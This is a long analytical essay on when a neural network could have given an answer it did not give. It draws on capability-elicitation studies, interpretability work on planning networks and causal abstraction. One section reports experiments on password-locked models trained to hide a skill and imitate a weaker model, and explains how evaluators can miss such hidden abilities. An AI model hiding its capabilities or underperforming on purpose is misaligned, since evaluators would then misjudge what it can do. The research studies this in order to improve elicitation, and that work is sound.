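A network can also answer reliably by memorising answers or using shortcuts. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, the upper threshold separates stable capability from lucky guesses, but it does not exclude memorised answers. Harding and Sharadin report a study showing that GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard set of cause-and-effect questions. They also describe an older model, BERT, that scored well on judging whether one statement follows from others, largely by using three shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises.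 Its performance dropped on examples researchers wrote to make the shortcuts fail.

### One prompt fails and another succeeds

Suppose the earlier model, which names "Canberra" as Australia's capital with one wording and "Sydney" with another, gets 95 of 100 countries' capitals right with the first wording and 70 with the second. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model is able to name capitals because it is enough that it does so reliably under one set of conditions. The second wording affects its performance but not its competence, as bad lighting might for an expert in Chinese vases.

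The claim that the model could have answered "Canberra" when it answered "Sydney" is true of its general ability, but false of its specific ability if we hold the second wording fixed. The model is more like the pianist than Ben, because no external barrier blocked the right answer. The same weights produce "Canberra" in one context and produced "Sydney" in the other.

The behavioural test works poorly on this example. Rewording a question is supposed to be irrelevant to the task, so it shouldn't change an output directed at the task. Here it changes "Canberra" to "Sydney". Applied strictly, the test would imply that neither answer was directed at naming the capital, and the procedure would discard both. We would then lose the cases in which we most want to know whether the model was able to do better. Harding and Sharadin present the test as only one way to apply their definition, and an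 evaluator could relax it by requiring that *most* rewordings leave the answer unchanged, but would then have another threshold to choose.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers to representative inputs, and *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. A reasonable prompt does not itself supply the capability. For example, a prompt can reasonably ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but not include a French–English dictionary.

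Harding and Sharadin's test can reveal that the model is using the dictionary in its prompt, but only if somebody thinks to alter the dictionary. Otherwise, the output changes with the French word and stays the same when the prompt is reworded, so the model appears to translate. If we change the entry for "chien" from "dog" to "table" and the model now answers "table", it was looking words up.

### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

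When an ordinary model fails to show an ability, we seldom know whether the model has it. Greenblatt and colleagues mention an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated, but few such cases are known. They therefore built models that they knew had a hidden ability. They trained a capable model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the strong answers without the password.

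The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and four kinds of task: 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 pieces of faulty code to criticise, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions. For the first three, the weak answers came from a model with 1 billion parameters. The researchers tested each model on problems kept out of training and measured the share it solved under greedy decoding.

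Further training on good answers recovered the hidden skills with very little data. On tasks that required long answers, a single worked example was often enough to recover most of the lost performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. Recovering performance on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains much less information. Training on one recognisable subset of problems also restored performance on others, and could even restore skills that the researchers had locked with a different password.

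One worked program cannot teach a model to program in general, so this training must have drawn on an ability the model already had. The evidence is weaker when recovery takes hundreds of examples, and for code criticism, where training on reference answers never brought the model up to the level it reached with the password. The model still had the skill, though, because training on examples written by the strong model brought performance very close to the password level on every task.

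Training on poor examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, recovered only part of the hidden performance, though enough to exceed Llama's own level. *Reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model's good outputs instead of showing it good ones, recovered most of the performance when the answers it started from were good enough. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that these methods may be unreliable when a model's skills exceed those of the people who write the examples.

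The experiments also show how a behavioural evaluation can go wrong. The password is part of the prompt, so it is one of Harding and Sharadin's background conditions, and the locked model has the ability by their definition. An evaluator who does not know the password will leave it out of her list of conditions and conclude that the ability is absent. This is the same mistake as saying that Jim has no button for the autopilot because the three he pressed did nothing. She also cannot easily tell whether the weak answers were failed attempts to solve the problem or successful imitations of a weaker model, because both explanations predict the same outputs until the prompt includes the password.

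### When does training reveal an ability, and when does it create one?

On Harding and Sharadin's account, training strictly never reveals an ability in the same model, because different weights make a different model. They accept that the trained model can be evidence about the original. If an ability appears after very little further training, compared with what the model has already had, the original probably had it too. Greenblatt and colleagues instead say that a model has only the abilities that some reasonable prompt would bring out, so a skill that appears after training on one example but under no reasonable prompt would not count.

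We can't infer what changed inside the network from either the amount of training or the response to prompts. Two variants of the example network show this. Both have a third input, p, which is 1 when the request comes in a familiar format and 0 otherwise.

- In the *gated* network, h2 = ReLU(x2 − 10 + 10·p), and the rest is as before.
- In the *severed* network, h2 = ReLU(x2), but the weight from h2 to B's logit is 0, so zB = h1.

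With p = 0, the two give identical logits on all four inputs in the network's table and never prefer B. They differ in other conditions, for example on x1 = 1 and x2 = 2.

| Network | zA, zB with p = 0 | zA, zB with p = 1 | zA, zB with p = 0 and h2 set to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 2, 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Severed | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |

The gated network has the ability to name the larger input, but the unfamiliar format prevents it from doing so, whereas the severed network lacks the ability. Setting h2 to 2 by hand shows this difference even to someone who has never seen the familiar format. This patch avoids the problem of unnatural states because the familiar format produces the same hidden values.

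Suppose we train both networks with p = 0 on two examples, (1, 0) with the answer A and (1, 2) with the answer B. Ordinary training adjusts each weight according to how much a tiny change in it would improve the output. In the severed network, a tiny increase in the weight from h2 makes B more likely on (1, 2) and has no effect on (1, 0), so training builds the missing connection and the network easily acquires the ability it lacked. In the gated network, h2 stays at 0 after any tiny change to the gate. The later weights then act on the same values for both examples, so adjusting those weights cannot separate the two, and training does not recover the ability this network had.

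Real language models have many more routes that training can change, and Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models recovered quickly. But the variants show that ease of training is only indirect evidence that a model already had a skill. This evidence is strongest when the model could not have learned the skill from the training data, as when the data is a single worked program. Comparing the model with one that certainly lacks the skill would strengthen the evidence further. If the same examples improve both models equally, both probably learned something from them.

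For many skills, the question has no sharp answer. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and a model gets each one right with a probability of 0.4. It solves the whole problem with a probability of 0.4^5, or about 1 per cent. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.9, the model solves the problem about 59 per cent of the time. If being able to solve the problem means succeeding at least half the time, then training created that ability. But the same change in the weights can also be described as making the model more reliable at single steps it could already do.

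Training can also make a model stop attempting something. Harding and Sharadin think this is the usual effect of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people's preferences between outputs guide further training. A model trained this way produces hate speech far less often, but a little more training or an unusual prompt can bring it back. They conclude that the model keeps the ability but tries to use it less often. If the training worked so well that no prompt ever led to an attempt, we would want to say that the model had lost the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, as in Larry's case.

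The suggested remedy is to require that the attempt be available to the model, and to measure availability by the probability that the model produces outputs that would count as making the attempt. It is hard to say what makes an attempt available to a person, but for a network we can at least estimate this probability. We still have to decide how low it must be before we say that the model is unable to try.

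### What the weights can settle

Whether h2 is connected to B's logit is a fact about the network that an experimenter can establish without any view on what abilities are. The same is true of how a network gets its right answers. A lookup table with entries for (1, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1) would name the larger input in those cases as well as the example network does. By looking inside, we could learn which of the two we had, and so what would happen on (3, 5), but not whether the table has the ability to name the larger input. If only those three inputs ever occur where the system is in use, Harding and Sharadin would grant it an ability specific to that setting.

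To decide whether a network was able to give an answer it did not give, someone has to specify the task, the range of queries, the acceptable prompts, the required success rate and how much further training, if any, is allowed. The weights do not determine these choices, but once they are made, the weights and any facts outside the network that make an answer correct determine whether the network meets the standard.

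Mechanistic evidence is most valuable when the claim is that a model *cannot* do something. Behavioural tests can show that an ability is present, but when a model fails them, it is always possible that another prompt would have worked. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 prompts of just 20 tokens. In the severed network, zA − zB = h1 for every input, and h1 is never negative, so B never gets the higher logit. Such an argument would be far harder to find for a language model with billions of weights, but only something like it could rule out that an untried prompt would work.

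## Does the network represent the answers it does not give?

When a chess program examines a move and rejects it, the rejected move plays a part in the computation that picks another move. We can then say that the program could have made the rejected move and be describing that particular run, without relying on a random draw, a different prompt or a coarser description. To say the same of a neural network, we would have to find representations of the rejected answers in its activations.

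### "Could" as a label in a search

In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks readers to explain "could" without words such as "can" or "possible". His own explanation starts with planners, some of the oldest AI programs, which search for a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In one method, *forward chaining*, the program keeps a list of states it has found a way to reach. It adds any state that an action leads to from a state already on the list, and it has a plan once the list includes the goal. Someone in San Jose who knows the road to San Francisco, and the road from there to Berkeley, has Berkeley on her list even if she never leaves home.

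A planner labels states "reachable" based on the actions that lead to them, so it must give its actions that label from the start. If it marked all its actions but one as unreachable because it will perform only one, it would have nothing to search. Yudkowsky thinks that our sense of being able to do several things is how this label feels from the inside. When people hear that the world is deterministic, they take it to mean that all their actions but one are labelled "ruled out", which is a different claim. "I could jump off that cliff" is true in the reachability sense, although the speaker's brain may make it physically impossible for them to choose to jump. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from the "could" that gives an event some probability, as in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which does not mean that the speaker could have one whenever they wanted.

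In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader objected that someone ignorant of astronomy might equally say that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit if it wanted to be. But we can examine a planner and check that its output depends on a comparison between options it represents, whereas nothing in Mars represents other positions or compares them to determine its path.

### Choosing by comparing results

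The computer scientist John McCarthy developed a similar idea in more detail. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides a decision into two stages. The agent first works out which actions are available and what each would lead to, and then performs the one whose result it prefers. For two actions, a1 and a2, in a situation s:

Choose(a1, a2, s) = a1 if the agent prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), and a2 otherwise

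McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who always prefers the situation in which he is richer. One action would leave him with 2 million dollars and the other with 1 million. The first-stage theory gives the result of each action but leaves open which one John will perform. Once we add his preference, it follows that he performs the first. The whole process is deterministic, although it includes a theory with branches.

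List's histories branch because a description of the agent leaves out physical detail, and critics such as Gebharter suspect that the branching only reflects ignorance. John's branches, by contrast, are part of the mechanism. Somebody who knew John's complete microstate would still find both results represented in it, and would need both to explain why he acted as he did.

McCarthy credits chess programs with free will in a limited sense that leaves out praise, blame and any awareness of having choices, which he thinks require more structure. An earlier paper, McCarthy (2000), describes how a typical chess program lists the legal moves, computes a score for each, and makes the move with the highest score or the first that is good enough.

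Yudkowsky goes further and claims that nobody can write a decision algorithm that directly outputs the only action it can output. McCarthy has a counterexample. The usual program for noughts and crosses looks ahead, but a program that looked up the right move for each position in a table would play exactly the same way without considering any alternatives. Ken Thompson built such tables for chess endgames with five or fewer pieces. So whether a system has this kind of free will depends on its internal structure, not only on its behaviour.

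Behaviour can still provide evidence when a lookup table would be implausible. McCarthy proposes an experiment in which an ape moves a lever to push a prize off one side of a shelf or the other. The prize then bounces off six baffles and lands with either the ape or a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. If the ape practised on 32 of them and then got the other 32 right without further trial and error, McCarthy would conclude that it was predicting the bounces. But the ape might predict the prize's path from only one side of the shelf, without comparing it with the path from the other.

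### What an automaton can do

McCarthy and Hayes's *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969) defined "can" for deterministic machines without mentioning anything the machine represents. It treats the world as a set of connected parts that send each other signals. To find out what one part can do, we cut its output lines and send our own signals along them. The part can bring about a condition if some sequence of these signals would do so.

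In their example, three parts start in state 0. At each step, the second part adds the first part's signal plus twice the third part's signal to its own state. The first part sends 2 at the start and 1 at every later step, while the third always sends 0. The second part therefore goes from state 0 to state 2 and keeps rising, so it is never in state 1.

- The first part *can* put it in state 1, because if we cut the first part's line and send 1 instead of 2, the second part goes to state 1.
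- The third part *cannot*, because the second part receives 2 from the first whatever we send along the third part's line, and its state never falls.

The first part can but won't, and no randomness is involved.

Whether we say a person can do something depends on where we cut his connection to the world. If we cut at the joints, we have to say that he can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would achieve it. If we cut at the nerves that lead to his muscles, he cannot do that, but he can ride a unicycle, even if he never learned how. If we cut at an imagined "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain, he cannot dial the President's secret number, because he doesn't know it. McCarthy and Hayes conclude that we should not look for a single best notion of "can".

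The same is true of networks. If we cut after the decoding step, every network with an output B can output B. If we cut between the hidden units and the logits, the example network can output B, because it does so whenever h2 is greater than h1. With the same cut, the severed network from the last section cannot, because no values of its hidden units give B the higher logit.

McCarthy (2000) calls what a system can achieve in this sense the *external* aspect of free will, and the agent's own knowledge of what it can achieve the *introspective* aspect. Neither guarantees the other. A man who doesn't know that the door is locked may consider leaving a room and decide to stay. He represents leaving as reachable, but it isn't. In the example network, B is reachable from the hidden units, but as far as we have seen, nothing represents it as reachable.

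### What would follow from the action not chosen?

All these accounts explain "could" in terms of what *would* happen if the agent acted in a certain way. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue that this "would" is hard to define for a deterministic procedure. If the procedure will select A, then "it selects B" contradicts facts about its code, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

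Cutting the output line avoids the contradiction, but it can give questionable results. Soares and Fallenstein describe two identical programs that each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose we cut one program's output line and treat the other as cooperating with a fixed probability p. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so defecting always looks better. But the programs are identical, so they must make the same choice. The only possible payoffs are therefore 2 and 1, and cooperating gives the higher one. Many decision theorists nevertheless defend defection. To favour cooperation, we have to suppose that the *algorithm* had a different output, which is logically impossible.

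Soares and Fallenstein try to handle such suppositions with formal proofs. Their procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and looks for an action that provably leads to each. Suppose High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and we use the procedure to judge the options of a program that always outputs Low. We can prove that this program does not output Med. We can therefore also prove that *if* it outputs Med, the outcome is 3, because a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. If the procedure tries Med before High, it wrongly recommends Med.

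The error does not arise when the procedure judges its own options. Suppose it could prove that it will not choose some action. It could then prove that this action leads to the best outcome, and would have to return either that action or another that provably does just as well. Returning the first would contradict the proof that it won't choose it, so it returns the other, which really is best. If no such proof exists, there is nothing to cause the error. A comment on the forum post *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"* describes a cruder safeguard, the "chicken rule", which makes a procedure do the opposite of anything it proves about its own choice, so that it can never prove what it will choose.

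No computer could run Soares and Fallenstein's procedure, because it requires a way to tell whether a proof exists. They intend it as a definition of the best action and admit that its failure on other programs is troubling. The same problem that arises when the procedure evaluates the program that outputs Low also arises for someone who knows all the weights of the example network. She can prove that greedy decoding does not give B on (1, 0), so she cannot work out from logic alone what would follow if it did.

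An ordinary planner avoids the problem because its model is less complete. McCarthy points out that the results an agent computes are approximations, not full states of the world. Greedy John's theory describes his wealth after each action but doesn't describe his brain in a way that would let him derive his choice. A chess program likewise represents the board but not its own code, so supposing that it moves the bishop doesn't contradict its model.

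### From a score to an option

Greedy John looks very much like the example network on input (1, 0). The network computes 2 for A and 1 for B and outputs the one with the larger number. John computes 2 million for one action and 1 million for the other, and also picks the one with the larger number. If John has options and the network doesn't, the difference must lie in what the numbers represent.

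John's numbers represent what would happen after each action. If somebody offered him 3 million dollars for the second action, the number for that action would change and he would switch. But the network's logit for B is h1 + h2, whatever happens after it outputs B. McCarthy considers a more general theory in which agents have preferences between actions without regard to results. The example network would satisfy this theory, since we could say it prefers whichever output has the higher logit. McCarthy doubts the theory because he cannot see how to represent ordinary preferences between actions except as preferences between results.

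We can therefore distinguish three things that somebody might mean by saying that a network represented B.

| What the network contains | How to test for it | Example network on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A score for B | Read the logits | Present: zB = 1 |
| An active feature for B as a possible answer | Find a pattern that stands for B, and check that changing it changes how likely B is | Absent |
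| A comparison of B's results with A's | Change the represented result of B, and check whether the choice changes | Absent |

A language model is harder to classify than John. If a prompt says that one answer will cost the user money, the logits may change because the model computed the consequences, or because training made it react to such wording. Either process would produce the same text, so the third test requires examining the model's internal computation.

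### A network that plans its moves

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning and has no separate model of the rules. The network is recurrent, which means it repeats its computation using its own earlier activations, in this case three times before each move. They count the network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

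To look for plans, they trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if it would not. The probe used only the activations at that square, and did far better than a probe given the board instead. The predicted directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

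The researchers then tested whether the agent acts on these plans. They used 200 levels where the agent itself had a short route and a long one, and 200 where a box did. The agent normally chose the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and a pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The agent then chose the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of the first group and 56 to 81 per cent of the second, depending on which layer they changed. With random patterns of similar size, it did so in 28 to 34 per cent and 4 to 32 per cent respectively.

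This is strong evidence that the agent follows the plan in its activations, but weaker evidence that it represents alternatives. The researchers put the long route there themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent had considered it. The probes also predict what the agent *will* do, which doesn't show that it represents the actions it rejects.

The evidence that the agent evaluates plans consists of examples. In one, the decoded plan changed from a direct route, which turned out to be blocked, to a longer one. In another, the agent switched the targets it planned to use for different boxes. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the decoded plans became better predictions of its later moves. The agent may have been rejecting bad routes, but filling in the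 missing parts of a single route would produce the same improvement.

At FAR.AI, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network of the same type in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They found a plan in its activations that predicted moves about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a follow-up by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), describes how the network builds the plan. The network's state consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid that matches the board. The researchers identified 59 of them as *path channels*, in which a high value at a square usually means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction.

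Erasing what the path channels carried over from one step to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and erasing the same number of randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. In a separate test on 10,000 moves, changing the channels for box and agent movement made the agent take a different action, chosen by the experimenters, 88.1 per cent of the time.

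The weights extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values from the obstacle travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can take over. Where paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar weights in four other separately trained networks.

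If this description is right, a rejected route was active in the network, and the network dropped it because of where it led. That is close to the comparison in the third row of the table. The process is more like a chess program that takes the first acceptable move than one that ranks every move, since a route can be dropped without being scored against its rival. A direct test would remove the negative value that made the network drop a route and check whether the agent then follows that route. The experiments with the highest success rates changed the planned moves, which shows that plans affect the agent's behaviour but not on what basis the network compared them.

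### Words a model is poised to say

A language model runs through its layers only once per token, so it has less room for this kind of repeated search, but it may still represent several candidates at once. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that when a language model writes rhyming verse, candidate words for the end of a line are active before it writes the line. A candidate that influences the line without being chosen would meet the second standard. To meet the third, the model would also have to represent how the line would turn out with each candidate and select a word on that basis.

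*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers a more general way to find such candidates. The paper (2026) calls a representation *verbalizable* if the model is poised to put it into words, should the occasion arise. The word contains its own "could", which the paper defines by averaging. The researchers ran a model on 1,000 prompts and measured how a small change in an activation h at layer ℓ would alter the final layer, at the same position t and at every later position t′:

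J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over positions and prompts

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The researchers call this method the *Jacobian lens*.

Because the lens averages across runs, it measures what an activation tends to do, which can differ from what it does in a particular run. In the gated network, x2 affects B's logit only if a request comes in a familiar format, which opens the gate. Suppose every request has x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, and half come in that format. B's logit rises by 1 per unit of x2 when the gate is open and by 0 when it is closed, so the average rate is 0.5. For a request in the unfamiliar format, the average rates give B a score of 1 from x1 plus 0.5 × 2 = 1 from x2, or 2 in total, but B's actual logit is 1. So a high lens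 score indicates something like a general ability to say a word, and doesn't show that the model was about to say it in this context.

The lens does reveal content that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. While Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, words such as "halfway" and "done" ranked high in the middle layers. When the researchers suppressed the verbalizable representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. If a language model compares answers before giving one, these representations are a plausible place to look for the comparison.

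But a word that the lens shows as active need not be a candidate answer. The lens showed "damn" when a model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, and "manipulation" in tests of a model's conduct. A representation of manipulation might mean that the model is considering it, is responding to its presence in the prompt or has already ruled it out. To tell these apart, we would have to strengthen the representation and see whether the model becomes more likely to manipulate. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

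### Agents that choose without comparing

McCarthy accepts that his standard excludes almost all animal behaviour. He suspects that a frog that sees two flies reacts to one of them without considering what catching the other would be like. He would change his mind if the frog's brain responded to the sight of each fly as it does to the taste, and the frog then chose consistently on that basis. Much human action also fails the standard because practice often replaces comparison with an automatic response, as when an experienced driver brakes without considering what would happen if she didn't.

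We would still say that the driver could have kept going, and that an honest witness who never thought of lying could have lied. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that our algorithms may never list many of the things we could do. He suggested talking instead about the states an agent can represent. That would count lying as an option for the witness, but the definition then uses the very "can" that Yudkowsky wanted to explain.

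Requiring a comparison would also give better reasoners fewer options. Yudkowsky describes a puzzle in which we have to cover one of several boards with dominoes. Colouring the squares shows that we can't cover some of the boards, so we never consider where to place dominoes on them, even though we could have placed some there. McCarthy notices a similar pattern in how people dismiss an action with obviously bad results, saying that they could do it but "really can't".

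So comparison is too strict a standard for what is *open* to an agent. McCarthy and Hayes's "can", or an account of ability, describes that better. Comparison is the right standard for the claim that an agent *considered* B and decided against it, because neither a score nor an active feature shows that B's results contributed to its rejection.

When a network answers without comparing options, the comparison may have happened earlier. Somebody had to work out the best chess moves before a program could look them up. Similarly, reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights according to which outputs earned a higher reward, so a network may output A now because B did worse in training. If B becomes the better answer, an agent that compares results can switch as soon as it learns of the change. A network that only reacts will keep giving A until it is retrained, unless its earlier training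 also taught it to react to such news.

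## Can an agential description be mapped onto the mechanism?

Suppose we say the example network outputs A on (1, 0) because it prefers A, and would have output B if it had preferred B. We can't test this claim until we know which numbers in the network correspond to its preference and how to change them so that it prefers B. Causal abstraction, the relation between a simple causal model and a detailed one, provides a way to test it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account.

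### Two models and a map

A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for each one that computes its value from the others. The *low-level model* here is the network itself, with its inputs, hidden units and logits. The *high-level model* is the simpler account that we want to test. Ours has the same two inputs, one variable in the middle, and an output:

- "Prefers B" is true if x2 is greater than x1, and false otherwise.
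- The output is B if "prefers B" is true, and A otherwise.

We will use only inputs that are unequal and not negative, so "prefers B" is true exactly when h2 exceeds h1.

An *alignment* connects the two models. It gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, and a rule that translates the values in the group into a value of the high-level variable. No two groups overlap. The high-level model ignores any low-level variables that are left over. It is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the alignment covers,

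translation of (the network's run under i) = the high-level model's run under (translation of i)

We can intervene on the network and translate the result into the high-level model's terms, or we can translate the intervention first and then run the high-level model. For the mapping to hold, both routes must give the same result. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the two models then agree on hypothetical statements ("if this were to happen, that would follow") as well as factual ones.

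### Swapping a variable between two runs

Researchers usually test an alignment with *interchange interventions*, which give a variable the value it has on a different input. For a *base* input and a *source* input, the steps are as follows:

1. Run the high-level model on the source and note the value of the variable.
2. Run the high-level model on the base with the variable fixed at that value, and note the output.
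3. In the network, patch the activations that the alignment assigns to the variable from the run on the source into the run on the base.
4. Check whether the two outputs match.

The first two steps add a prediction to ordinary activation patching, so the result can count for or against a particular high-level description. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output matches the prediction.

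We might first align "prefers B" with h2 alone, since h2 contributes only to B's logit. The table shows two tests of this alignment and one test of aligning "prefers B" with h2 − h1 instead.

| Aligned with | Base | Source | h1, h2 after the swap | zA, zB | Network's output | High-level output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h2 | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | B | B |
| h2 | (3, 0) | (1, 2) | 3, 2 | 6, 5 | A | B |
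| h2 − h1 | (3, 0) | (1, 3) | 0.5, 2.5 | 1, 3 | B | B |

The first swap succeeds, but the second fails. On (1, 2), "prefers B" is true, so the high-level model outputs B whatever the base is. In the network, h2 = 2 produces B when h1 is 1 but not when h1 is 3.

The failure is easy to miss if we look only at accuracy. With (1, 0), (1, 2), (3, 0) and (3, 4) as both bases and sources, the alignment with h2 gets 14 of the 16 pairs right, or 87.5 per cent. With the same network, accuracy rises to 97.5 per cent if only one base run in ten has x1 = 3, and to 100 per cent if none does. Geiger and colleagues allow for approximate abstractions, but under their definition the researcher must specify how likely each intervention is and how to combine the errors. Averaging the errors can hide failures that a worst-case measure would reveal.

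To test the difference, we describe the hidden units with two new numbers, the sum s = h1 + h2 and the difference d = h2 − h1. This loses no information, because we can recover h1 as (s − d)/2 and h2 as (s + d)/2. The base (3, 0) has sum 3 and difference −3, and the source (1, 3) has difference 2. We keep the base's sum and replace its difference with the source's, which gives h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 2.5. The logits are then 1 and 3, so the network outputs B.

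This alignment passes for every base and source, since zB − zA = d and the sum has no effect on which logit is higher. Some swaps create states that no input produces. On the base (1, 0), for example, a difference of 2 makes h1 = −0.5, which ReLU never outputs. The logits are then zA = −1 and zB = 1, so the output is still B because zB is higher, as in the ordinary case.

The high-level model also merges all positive differences into one value, "true". Geiger and colleagues illustrate why with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red is shown a crimson target. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecks because the target is crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Similarly, "it output B because the difference was 2" is true but more specific than necessary.

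Changing from h1 and h2 to s and d is a 45-degree rotation, apart from a change of scale. In a real network, researchers do not know the right rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search* learns one by adjusting it until the swaps produce the outputs that the high-level model predicts. Geiger and colleagues trained a network on a task with four shapes in two pairs, in which the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. They could not tell from the network's weights whether it used this algorithm, but the search found a rotation under which the algorithm was an abstraction of the network.

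### What has to stay the same?

Even in the example network, "if it had preferred B" could describe more than one change. We kept the sum of the hidden units fixed when we changed their difference, but we could have kept either unit fixed instead. So there are at least three ways to make the difference 2 on the base (3, 0).

| Held fixed | h1, h2 | zA, zB | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | 0.5, 2.5 | 1, 3 | B |
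| h1 | 3, 5 | 6, 8 | B |
| h2 | −2, 0 | −4, −2 | B |

All three alignments have perfect accuracy, but they place the preference in different parts of the network, because the first changes both units, the second only h2 and the third only h1. The states the first two produce also occur on the ordinary inputs (0.5, 2.5) and (3, 5), while no input produces the third. If we allow only rotations, we have to choose the first. But we chose that restriction ourselves, and nothing in the network gives us a reason to hold the sum fixed rather than some other quantity.

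The choice doesn't affect whether the network would have output B, or B's probability under sampling, which is 0.881 in all three cases. But it does affect other things, such as how high the logits would have been. A high-level counterfactual can therefore determine the output without determining the rest of the mechanism.

### How much freedom may the map have?

Philosophers faced a more serious version of this problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. An early answer was that the object's states must map onto the computation's states in the right order. On that definition, a stone warming in the sun would carry out almost any calculation, because we can label its successive temperatures as the calculation's steps. David Chalmers replied that the object must also have separate parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. Geiger,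 Harding and Icard develop this reply with causal abstraction, and they warn that allowing too many kinds of map would lead us to attribute too many representations to a system.

That warning turns out to apply to neural networks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be as complicated as we like, then any algorithm is an abstraction of any network that solves the same task. Besides solving the task, the network and the algorithm have to meet four conditions:

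- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can be matched in order to the layers of the network.

The first two conditions mean that a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the activations and compute what the algorithm would do with it. The third condition means that some activations lead to the algorithm's answer, and the map can put them in place. The map then performs all of the algorithm's computation.

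Unrestricted maps are a serious problem for agential descriptions. McCarthy distinguished a program that predicts the result of each move from one that looks up the right move in a table. Suppose a network uses a lookup table but meets the four conditions. If the map is unrestricted, the algorithm that compares results would pass every interchange test on the network, even though the network never compares anything.

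Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one of their tasks, a sentence introduces two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Their most flexible maps aligned an algorithm for this task with language models whose weights were still random, with 100 per cent accuracy. The team also found good alignments for two small trained models that had never learned the task.

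Two of their results suggest how to guard against this. With rotations, accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as we would expect if the alignment reflected something the model had learned. The flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the map's training data. A map that contributes the algorithm itself has to learn it from examples, so testing on unfamiliar cases can expose it. Sutter and colleagues admit that they have no formal argument for preferring rotations. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task.

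Restricting the map to rotations doesn't completely remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that uses "is" or "are" correctly, with an extra unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the verb.

Suppose the extra unit is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. A second unit is −0.5 for a singular subject, and the model writes "are" when this unit is above 0. We run the model on a sentence about a man and swap in the value from a sentence about a woman, but only along the direction that combines the two units equally. The runs differ by 2 in the extra unit, and the swap divides this difference equally between the units, as in Makelov, Lange and Nanda's toy network, adding 1 to each. The second unit rises to 0.5 and the model writes "The man are", which makes it look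 as though the subject's sex controls the verb.

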